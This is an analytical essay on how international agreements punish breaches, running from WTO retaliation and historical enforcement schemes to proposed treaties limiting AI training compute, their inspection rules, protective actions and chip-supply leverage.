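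The United States' trading partners still mostly responded separately to its tariffs. China and Canada imposed tariffs of their own in 2025. The EU, which sets a common tariff for its 27 member states, approved a list of American goods to tax, then suspended it after reaching a deal with Washington. That year's negotiations led to fourteen bilateral arrangements with the United States. Ossa writes that in each one, the partner gave the United States tariff concessions that it did not extend to other countries, while American tariffs stayed largely in place.

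Governments had already responded outside the WTO in 2018, when the United States imposed a broad range of tariffs and Canada, Mexico and others retaliated without waiting for a ruling. *Negative Reciprocity* (2023) describes this as a strategy they had learnt at the WTO. But neither episode involved the general withdrawal of cooperation that community enforcement requires. In 2025 each government had a good reason to settle early. A country that obtained a lower tariff than its competitors could take some of their sales in the American market, whereas one that held out for a joint response risked a higher tariff and could not be sure that the others would hold out too.

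This has not brought down the whole system. The United States accounted for about 14% of world import demand in 2024. According to Ossa, about 72% of world trade in goods still takes place at the tariffs that WTO members offer one another on equal terms, and another 16% under preferential agreements that build on WTO rules. These shares cover only tariffs, so they don't measure how well governments follow the rules on subsidies or regulation. But they do show that most countries have not responded to one member's large breach by abandoning their promises to the rest. That restraint protects trade among the other members, but it also spares the United States the heavier losses that a collective response could have imposed.

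Brazil is now testing how far the formal procedure can still help a single complainant. The United States has imposed an additional 25% duty on most Brazilian goods after an investigation into Brazilian policies, and another of 12.5% after an investigation into forced labour, with some products exempt from each. The two governments held consultations on 25 September 2026 but did not settle the dispute. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel, and the United States objected, which the rules allow it to do once. If Brazil asks again, it will get its panel unless every member present, including Brazil, agrees not to set one up. Brazil may well win, but the United States can then block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer functions. Brazil would then have to decide whether to retaliate under its own law, without the WTO's permission and probably without help.

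## Transferring, sharing or delegating the right to punish

A party that wins its case but cannot hurt the violator can transfer its right to punish to somebody stronger, share the right with other parties, or delegate enforcement to a body that acts for all parties.

### Selling the claim

From about 930 to 1262, Iceland had courts and a legislature but no king, police or public prosecutors. Even a killing was a private matter, and the victim's family sued the killer for compensation. A poor farmer might therefore win a case against a powerful neighbour and still be unable to collect. The economist David Friedman pointed out in 1979 that the farmer could sell or give his claim to a stronger man, who would pursue it for the money and the reputation. A loser who refused to pay could be outlawed, and anyone was then free to kill him.

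Suppose the offender owes the farmer 10, and a chieftain would have to spend 4 to collect it. The chieftain will pay the farmer up to 6 for the claim. If no one else can enforce it, he may offer only 1, but the offender still loses 10. The deterrent therefore doesn't depend on how the buyer and the victim split the money, as long as the victim gets enough to bother selling.

Selling the right to punish depends on having a buyer who can stand up to the offender. By the thirteenth century a few families controlled most of Iceland's chieftaincies and were fighting each other, and from 1262 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. Friedman notes that the system had worked for some three centuries by then. But much of the evidence for it comes from sagas, which Icelanders wrote long after the events they describe.

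### Auctioning retaliation

In 2002 Mexico proposed something similar for the WTO. A member that could not make effective use of its right to retaliate would be able to transfer it to another member in exchange for an agreed benefit. Antigua, for example, could have sold its right to the European Union.

A country that bought the right to punish would get permission to break its own tariff promises to the violator. It could use this to protect an industry that competes with the violator's exports, or to gain leverage in a dispute of its own. A large country might also profit from the tariff itself, as in Maggi's model.

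Kyle Bagwell, Petros Mavroidis and Robert Staiger modelled an auction of the right to punish in 2003 and found that it could fail even when several countries wanted to see the right used. Suppose two large countries can bid, and the winner would gain 3 by using the right. The violator would then divert some of its goods to the other country, which would gain 2 from lower prices. If the seller won't accept less than 2, the buyer keeps at most 1, while the other country gets 2 without paying. Each would rather the other bought the right, so it may go unsold.

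The violator may also want to bid, to retire the right. In the model, it always wins if the rules let it bid. Suppose retaliation would cost it 8. It need only offer slightly more than 3, since neither of the other bidders would pay more. The injured party gets about 3 for a right it couldn't use, and nobody raises a tariff. But a violator that gains more than 3 from the breach will pay and continue it. The price also reflects what other countries would gain by retaliating, which may have little to do with the harm to the injured party.

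Changes to the WTO's dispute rules require consensus, so the members most likely to face retaliation could block Mexico's idea. The negotiations missed deadlines in 2003 and 2004, and members never adopted the idea. Members also had principled reasons to hesitate, since retaliation is supposed to restore the balance between two parties, but a buyer has lost nothing and may have its own motives for prolonging the dispute. A small country might also lose aid if it sold the right to retaliate against a major donor.

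Selling the right to retaliate would not have removed the cap on retaliation either. The European Union has a far larger market than Antigua, but if it had bought the right, it could still have retaliated by only $21 million a year.

### Collective retaliation

Developing countries have long preferred to share the right to punish. Brazil and Uruguay raised the idea of collective retaliation in the GATT in the 1960s, and groups of African and least developed countries revived it in 2002. The African proposal would have let all members suspend concessions against a developed country that broke its obligations to a developing one, without limiting the total to the victim's loss. If that limit had stayed, more members could have taken part in the punishment, but the total penalty would have been no larger.

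In 2000, the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn made a legal case for a more collective approach, arguing that WTO rules are binding law and that every member relies on their predictability, so a breach concerns all of them. In 2003, however, he argued that WTO obligations are mostly bundles of two-party duties. The positions are compatible because the first concerns what members should agree to and the second concerns what general law already provides. Under the later argument, though, members who want collective retaliation would have to write it into the rules.

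Third countries given the right to retaliate would then have to use it. Only four of the eight governments that won the right to retaliate over the Byrd Amendment did so, even though all eight had brought the case themselves. Members with no stake in a dispute would presumably be even more reluctant. Maggi's result that each of many third countries needs to contribute very little is somewhat reassuring, but even a small tariff increase can provoke a large trading partner.

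### Trade restrictions on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used shared trade restrictions for a slightly different purpose, to get countries to join. Its members agreed to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

The pressure to join grows with the membership. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but would lose 5 if no other country traded with it. If members make up 40% of the market, it would lose 2 by staying out, so it stays out. If they make up 80%, it would lose 4, so it joins. The protocol could take effect only once at least eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. In this example, that share would have been just enough to make joining worthwhile.

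By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The restrictions probably helped, but they weren't the only inducement. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and good substitutes became available. Members seldom had to apply the restrictions, so their effect is hard to measure.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" on similar lines in 2015. Members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no stable club reduced emissions by much without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff attracted few.

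A club can enforce a low carbon price much more easily than a high one, because the burden of cutting emissions rises faster than the price, while the loss from a 10% tariff stays the same. As a rough rule, doubling the price quadruples the burden, so raising it from $25 to $100 makes the burden about 16 times as large.

Nordhaus's club has an advantage over most collective punishment because large importers gain from a small tariff and so have a selfish reason to impose it. That gain might also tempt them to find fault with countries that had met the terms. Countries outside the club might retaliate, too. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them, but many of the countries the tariffs were aimed at would have to consent.

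Existing trade law is an obstacle even to measures much milder than a tariff on everything a country exports. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, such as steel and cement. WTO members agreed in September 2026 to set up a panel on a Russian complaint against the charge, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). The EU maintains that the charge is lawful.

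### Punishing states that stay out

Secondary sanctions penalise countries that deal with a violator, to make them join a punishment they would otherwise leave to others. A country that refuses to join may not be breaking any promise. India and China, for example, had not agreed to stop buying Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine.

The United States tried this on India in August 2025, when it added 25 percentage points to its tariffs on Indian goods because of India's purchases of Russian oil, bringing the total to 50%. By September, India's exports to the United States were down nearly 40% from May, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will India and China Be Able to Resist U.S. Sanctions*, but India was still resisting. The United States lifted the additional duty in February 2026. The White House's *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* gave India's commitment to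 stop importing Russian oil as one reason.

NDTV Profit's *Trump Eases Russian Oil Sanctions That Could Have Triggered 100% Tariffs* (2026) reports that India's imports of Russian oil rose again, despite its promise, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off the route for 40–50% of its oil. The February order also cited Indian promises to buy American energy and cooperate on defence, so the United States may have had other reasons for lifting the duty. The episode shows that a country with a large market can extract a commitment from a bystander, but that the bystander may abandon it when compliance becomes more expensive.

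Congress then tried to make such tariffs mandatory. Under section 113 of the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in July, the president "shall" raise duties on all goods from certain countries by up to 100% within 30 days. The duties apply to a country if it was among the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or natural gas in the previous 12 months and knowingly buys more after the deadline. They also apply to the five countries that did most to help Russia evade oil sanctions. Some gas importers are exempt if they bought less than 15% of Russia's gas exports and have taken significant steps to cut back. *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes the same tests for oil and gas buyers in the enacted law.

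The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) notes that the version of the act that the Senate passed in August leaves unclear whether a private company's purchases would count as its country's, and whether the president could treat the EU as a single country.

The Senate approved the law by 86 votes to 11 and the House by 262 to 159, according to PortNews' *Trump waives new US Russia sanctions, delaying shadow-fleet vessel review* (2026), and President Trump signed it on 18 September. On 16 October, two days before the tariffs were due to start, he issued an order that both set them at 100% and waived them. The waiver has no expiry date, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Trump Administration Waives New Russia Sanctions And Tariffs Under Graham Act* (2026).

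The law made it easy for the president to waive a tariff on an oil buyer. He only had to certify that the waiver was in the national interest and explain why. To end the tariff permanently, he had to certify that the country had stopped the purchases and promised not to resume them, and Congress then had 30 days to object.

He had strong reasons to use the waiver. CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil* describes it as part of an effort to bring down high oil prices, and congressional elections were less than three weeks away. The United States had the market power to hurt Russia's customers, and Congress had authorized the president to use it, but he was unwilling to accept the consequences at home. If a threatened penalty can be waived, its credibility depends on whoever can grant the waiver.

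Secondary sanctions also antagonise the countries whose help the punisher wants. The Tribune's *Trump waives Russia-related US sanctions that threatened 100% tariffs on India, China* (2026) quotes China's objection to "long-arm jurisdiction", which China says has no basis in international law, and reports an Indian warning that the tariffs could damage relations with Washington.

### Trade suspensions under the wildlife convention

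Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a committee of member governments can recommend that all members stop trading some or all protected species with a country. It has done so when countries failed to pass the necessary laws, report their trade or control smuggling. The recommendation isn't strictly binding, but the treaty allows members to impose stricter rules than it requires, so they can lawfully follow the recommendation.

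On 27 March 2023 the secretariat told members to suspend commercial trade with Mexico in all listed species. Mexico had not produced an adequate plan to stop illegal fishing for totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder smugglers sell in China. Nets set for totoaba also drown the vaquita, a porpoise species with perhaps ten animals left at the time. Mexico submitted a better plan, and the suspension ended within three weeks.

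No single victim could have imposed this penalty. The committee decided when members should act, and each member had to give up only a little trade. But Mexico got relief for producing an acceptable plan, not for reducing the number of nets in the water, so the speed of its response is weak evidence that the vaquita became safer. The penalty is also limited to wildlife products, so it is a weak threat to a country that exports few of them.

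### The Security Council and arms control

The penalties for breaking arms control treaties can be far more severe, because a breach can reach the UN Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports countries to the Council for breaking their agreements on nuclear inspections, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can refer especially grave cases. The Council can then order every UN member to impose sanctions. Duties under the UN Charter override those in other treaties, so even a country that the breach did not injure can cut off trade it had promised the violator.

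However, any of the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto such an order. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the Council resolved that year to impose measures if Syria failed to comply. In 2016 a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectorate concluded that Syrian government forces had used chlorine as a weapon in three attacks. In February 2017 nine of the Council's fifteen members voted for sanctions, which would normally have been enough, but Russia and China vetoed them. In 2021 the convention's members imposed a much lighter penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights.

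The Council avoided this problem when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so the veto protected the sanctions. The WTO's rules have similarly protected a winning complainant's request to retaliate since 1995. Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iran procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

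Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, which matters because governments have to carry out the sanctions. Permanent members are also unlikely to accept such a rule for themselves or their closest allies. This one was possible because all five had agreed to it in advance.

### Does institutional backing prevent retaliation?

An injured party that punishes with an organisation's support may also face less counter-punishment. Mertens examined this in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, using data on 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. Mertens counted a counter-sanction when the target imposed its own sanctions on the sender within 365 days.

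| Economy of the state or coalition imposing sanctions | Risk of counter-sanctions without backing | Risk with backing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Estimates from a statistical model show that backing lowered the risk of retaliation by about 3.8 percentage points on average, with nearly all the benefit going to weak senders. Strong ones rarely faced retaliation anyway. Mertens suggests that backing signals that other members may join in if the target escalates, and makes retaliation look less justified.

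Counter-sanctions were rare, with only 73 in the main sample. The evidence is also observational, and organisations may prefer to back sanctions that are unlikely to provoke a response. Mertens tried several ways of dealing with this, including comparing each pair of countries with itself over time. In the full model of that comparison, the general effect of backing was no longer statistically significant, but the additional benefit for weak senders was significant.

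One of the study's examples is weaker evidence than its statistics. In 2015 the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate by over $1 billion against American rules on labelling the origin of meat, and the United States did not retaliate in turn. But Congress repealed the rules that same month, so Canada and Mexico never raised their tariffs and the United States had nothing to retaliate against. The case is better evidence that the threat of authorised retaliation can produce compliance.

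An organisation can shield a bully as well as a victim, so its backing does not show that the state imposing sanctions was in the right. When Saudi Arabia froze new trade with Canada in 2018 because Canada had criticised its detention of activists, two regional organisations supported Saudi Arabia, and Canada did not retaliate.

### Ability, willingness and permission

The remedies supply different things, so their value depends on what the injured party lacks.

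| Remedy | Ability to hurt the violator | Willingness to act | Legal permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the right | Higher, up to any cap on the penalty | Only if a buyer gains | Requires a new rule at the WTO |
| Collective retaliation | Higher if the total penalty can grow | Little added | Requires a new rule at the WTO |
| Restrictions on outsiders | Grows with membership | Strong where members profit from the restrictions | Members consent, but outsiders may object |
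| Secondary sanctions | Higher if bystanders give in | Depends on the state that threatens them | Disputed |
| CITES suspensions | Limited to wildlife trade | Helped by a shared signal and a small sacrifice | Yes |
| Security Council sanctions | Potentially very high | Members have a duty to act but may evade it | Yes, unless a permanent member objects |

Antigua mainly lacked the ability to punish, and selling its right to do so would have helped only up to the small amount it was awarded. In the Syrian case, several powerful states were willing to impose sanctions, but the veto kept the Security Council from authorizing them. Neither ability nor permission was the problem with the tariffs on buyers of Russian oil.

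Willingness to punish is the hardest of the three to create by agreement. Governments can write a right or even a duty to punish into a treaty, but they will still try to avoid punishing when it hurts them. A more promising approach is to choose penalties that do the punishers little harm or benefit them, as CITES does with wildlife trade and Nordhaus's club would do with tariffs. But if the punishers profit, someone else has to decide who is in breach.

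## What proposed agreements on AI compute and training runs provide

An agreement to limit the training of AI models would also have to settle who decides that a party is in breach and who punishes it. Researchers have written several proposals and at least one full draft treaty. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building such AI, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

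### What the agreement would limit

Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal settings, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The draft sets limits on this number, called compute thresholds. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but a separate limit of 10²³ operations would restrict further training of them.

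The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training.

Proposed agreements usually control chips because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine critical to producing them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

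The number of operations used in training becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability over time. The number needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, just above the level that requires monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and lets the coalition lower its thresholds.

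### What exists in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI training is publicly known. The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. They held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Shortly before that agreement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The next round of dialogue was set for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

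Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government appears to have published results from a separate session of the dialogue. Nothing they have announced limits training or sets a penalty for breaking a promise.

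American export controls are the closest thing to a compute limit between the United States and China, but China never agreed to them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the best chips they could still get under licence.

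US controls on chip exports to China leave the United States with less to withhold later as a punishment. A country can threaten to stop selling chips only if it is selling them, and the threat is weak if the buyer is learning to do without them. If an agreement relaxed the controls in return for limits on training, the United States could punish a breach by restoring them, but China would have more computing power if the agreement broke down.

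### Who can block an inspection or a finding

The coalition in Scher and colleagues' draft has two main bodies: an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body that tracks chips and oversees monitoring. Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about any other. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify the matter. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the complainant can ask the Council to examine it and order an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take more drastic action.

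Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define the word. No article prevents an accused member from voting.

| Step | Who decides | Could an accused Council member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern | Any party | No |
| Inspecting a suspected site | The Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Pausing a monitored training run | The technical body | Yes, with its veto |
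| Finding a violation and calling for sanctions | The Council, probably by consensus | Probably |
| Taking protective action | Any party | No |

If Japan suspected that an American company was secretly training a model above the limit, it could complain and ask for an inspection, but the United States could refuse consent, and Japan has no vote on the Council. China could likewise block an inspection of its own sites, and either country could also protect an ally from inspection.

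The draft provides no other voting rule, even though ruling on a complaint is arguably reactive rather than "proactive". A different rule would hardly help with only two members. A majority would still require both votes, and barring the accused from voting would leave its main rival to judge the case alone. A neutral verdict would need a larger Council or an independent tribunal. The draft allows the Council to expand but leaves its membership to negotiation.

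The rule for starting inspections is easier to fix. Scher and colleagues modelled their draft's inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed this rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The convention's rule would work even for a Council of two, because if one member accused the other, nobody would be left to stop the inspection. The draft already guards against harassment by allowing at most 20 such inspections a year in any one party's territory.

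Even without a veto, the complaints procedure would be too slow to stop a large training run. Under the draft's assumptions about chip performance, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. In the five days allowed for clarification, they could perform more than 40 times that many. The draft therefore depends on inspectors who are already on site and can report a breach immediately.

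Those inspectors also give each of the two leading members a way to punish the other without the Council. Any training run between the two thresholds needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may withhold it. If China thought the United States was cheating, it could stop approving American runs. This would do China little direct harm, but the United States could respond by refusing to approve Chinese runs. The penalty would also affect only medium-sized runs, which may matter little to a country secretly working on a much larger one.

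### Protective action without a finding

Parties can impose the draft's strongest penalties without the Council's permission. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include sabotaging the work with cyber operations, seizing chips, and destroying AI hardware by military force. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party should first try other measures, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

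The draft treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party, so the duty not to develop it is interdependent and a breach injures all of them. The accuser doesn't have to prove intent, because unauthorised work that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes a breach easier to establish, but it also puts a company that slightly exceeds a threshold in the same category as a secret national programme. Only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would protect the company from a very harsh response.

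Other parties promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocations or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. Fear of revenge discouraged the most active punishers in the Rennes experiments, so the promise addresses a real obstacle. But it covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and a state whose data centre has been bombed will probably say that the attack did not meet them.

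The Council reviews every protective action afterwards. If the state that acted is a Council member, it can probably block a finding that it went too far, just as an accused member can block a finding that it cheated. The United States could therefore disable a Chinese data centre based on its own evidence and then prevent the Council from condemning it. China would have to decide alone whether to retaliate, and the promise not to retaliate would be no easier to enforce than the promise not to train.

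Every party has the right to take protective action, but few could use it against the strongest members. A small state might impose sanctions on the United States or China, but it could hardly seize their chips or survive a military confrontation. No party is required to act, because Article XII provides only that a party "may" do so. In practice, the United States and China would enforce the agreement against each other and, where their interests allowed, against everyone else.

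The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The article invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs. Some states also claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but a training run is a much less immediate danger than troops at a border. The Charter overrides other treaties, so the parties could not agree to set its limits aside. They could still use the milder penalties, many of which would be lawful as retorsion or countermeasures.

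A violator could not avoid enforcement by leaving the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain exposed to protective action afterwards. A government determined to build superintelligence might refuse to give up the chips. The other parties would then have to decide whether to use force, just as they would if it had stayed in the agreement.

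### Other ways to punish

Other proposals have different parties punish breaches. In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global "pause button" for computing power. Tamper-proof chips would enforce a cap on the number of operations or need a licence to keep working, and governments would support this with export controls and production limits. The countries that supply the chips and whoever issues the licences would punish breaches, mainly by cutting off computing power.

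Refusing to renew a chip's licence would be much easier than launching an attack, and might work fast enough to stop a training run. But the licensing body would have great power over every country that used the chips, and a government would hesitate to depend on chips that a rival could help switch off.

Scher and colleagues describe a two-party version in which American and Chinese officials install devices that let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. They leave this out of the draft, which they say is limited to minimal deterrence. The devices would give each side a powerful penalty that needs no help from third parties. But each side might also be tempted to use it in an unrelated dispute, or to use it first if it feared the other was about to.

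In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates civilian AI adequately. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. Members would therefore use trade to punish even breaches that had not injured them. However, once AI contributes to most manufactured goods, a full import ban on a large economy would be so disruptive that members might not carry it out.

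A threat to punish a breach is more credible when the penalty matches the breach's severity. Mauricio Baker and colleagues discuss graded penalties in a 2025 report that is mainly about verification. For example, a late declaration could lead to extra inspections, an undeclared chip cluster to a suspension of chip sales, and a large forbidden training run to broad sanctions. Scher and colleagues' draft offers a range of penalties but doesn't match them to particular breaches, so a violator could hope that the other parties would disagree about how severely to respond.

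### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter one another without a treaty. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

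Sabotage is self-help by the threatened state, which decides for itself when a rival has gone too far and carries out the punishment alone. Unlike the penalties in repeated games, it takes away what the violator hoped to gain, so it can deter even an impatient party.

However, sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a country that stands to gain a lot. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 to the country that completes it. If sabotage stops the project with probability q, the country expects to gain 100(1 − q) − 10, so it will go ahead unless q is at least 0.9. If success would be worth 1,000, q must be at least 0.99. Less reliable sabotage could deter a country that also feared war or sanctions, but that country might instead spend more on protecting the project.

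Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, partly because a state may not know how far its rival has got or whether an attack would stop it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, concluded the same year that the idea needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Even an unreliable threat may delay a project or make a government more willing to negotiate, but it is a poor basis for an agreement if a successful project would be worth the risk of sabotage.

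Article XII of the draft keeps the threat of sabotage but is meant to make it more predictable. The compute thresholds give states a clearer line than "a bid for dominance", and a party that acts on the threat must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. These provisions could help prevent an attack that results from a misunderstanding, but they would do less if both sides understood each other perfectly and one was determined to go ahead.

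### What punishment requires of verification

All these penalties depend on knowing who broke the limits. Scher and colleagues think that the largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate those with around 10,000 H100s. Smaller clusters are harder to find, and the draft's limit of 16 is deliberately ambitious.

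Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 technology, this would require people on site or continuous monitoring, using tools such as tamper-proof cameras and power meters. Chips that could securely report their own activity to a foreign inspector were perhaps two to five years away. Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, but that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. If the technical body can't verify that chips are complying, the draft requires their owner to turn them off, so other parties don't have to prove a breach before the chips stop.

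It is easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is helping with forbidden research. Scher and colleagues considered monitoring such research manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much. That assessment is now more than a year old, and they warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved.

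Evidence that convinces one government may not convince the others. If American intelligence learned of a secret Chinese training run from an informant, the United States could act on this, but sharing it might expose the source. Other parties would then see an attack or sanctions without seeing the evidence, and could reasonably wonder which country had broken the agreement. Inspectors' reports are more useful for collective punishment because every party can rely on them, but a suspected country with a seat on the Council can keep inspectors away from an undeclared site.

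## Whether AI agreements meet the same limits as trade rules

Under WTO rules, only a country that has brought a case may retaliate, and that country may be too small to hurt the violator. An agreement to limit AI training could give every party the right to respond, but whether anyone used that right effectively would depend mostly on who was cheating. A violator might also finish training before anyone punished it and gain something that no later penalty could take away, a problem that trade rules largely avoid.

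### Who may respond

A forbidden training run arguably injures every party. Each has given up advanced training because the others did, as in a disarmament treaty, so a serious breach would let all of them take countermeasures on their own account. A state that had promised to sell chips to the violator could then lawfully stop. (If it had made the promise under WTO rules, it would probably invoke their security exception as well.)

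This argument is weaker for a country with no company able to train an advanced model, because it gives up nothing by accepting the limit. A breach would still make it less safe, but the International Law Commission distinguishes disarmament from duties that protect a shared interest, such as a clean environment. If safety counts as a shared interest, the country might have only the right to demand that the violator stop. A treaty could settle the matter by stating that any training run above the limit injures every party.

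The rule that only the injured party may punish a breach is therefore the easiest obstacle to remove, but removing it may not achieve much. Most of the governments hurt by the American tariffs of 2025 negotiated separately, even though they were injured parties and the rule did not stop them from retaliating.

### Who would want to

When a breach injures every state, each can wait for another to act. In the earlier example of ten states, none would give up 5 to restore compliance that was worth only 4 to it. The stakes in AI may be much larger, though. Suppose each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and one state could remove the danger by giving up 5. A state that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would do this alone if it had to, since its expected loss is 10. A state that put the chance at 1% would not, since its expected loss is only 1.

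Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from over 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so roughly half or more thought it less likely than that. Governments that doubt the danger will be slow to give up trade or risk a confrontation over it.

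A violator could encourage other states' doubts and offer them access to its new models, much as the United States paid Brazil not to retaliate over American cotton subsidies. Governments also face less pressure at home to respond than they do in trade disputes. A foreign tariff costs particular exporters money, and they complain to their government, but no company loses sales because a rival state has made the world slightly more dangerous.

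The United States and China are the exceptions. Each fears the other's AI progress as a threat to itself, however dangerous it thinks AI is to the world, so each has its own reason to punish the other for a breach.

### Who could hurt the violator

Antigua could not find a tariff that would hurt the United States. An AI agreement could call on countries with much more leverage, because advanced chips depend on the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the chips to memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. The Netherlands or Taiwan could impose a loss that most victims of a breach could not, and South Korea could cut off supply from SK Hynix and Samsung. This needs less coordination than a general boycott, since a chip factory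 has to stop if it lacks any one essential input.

However, refusing to sell new chips does not affect those a violator already has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them to China. If 1% of China's chips performed like Nvidia's H100, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months. A large country could do that too with chips it already owns.

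Cutting off a state's supply of new chips hurts it gradually. If its rivals' computing power doubled every six months, the state would fall behind by a factor of four in one year and sixteen in two. Chip suppliers' threats are therefore much more effective against a programme that needs years than against a single training run that needs months.

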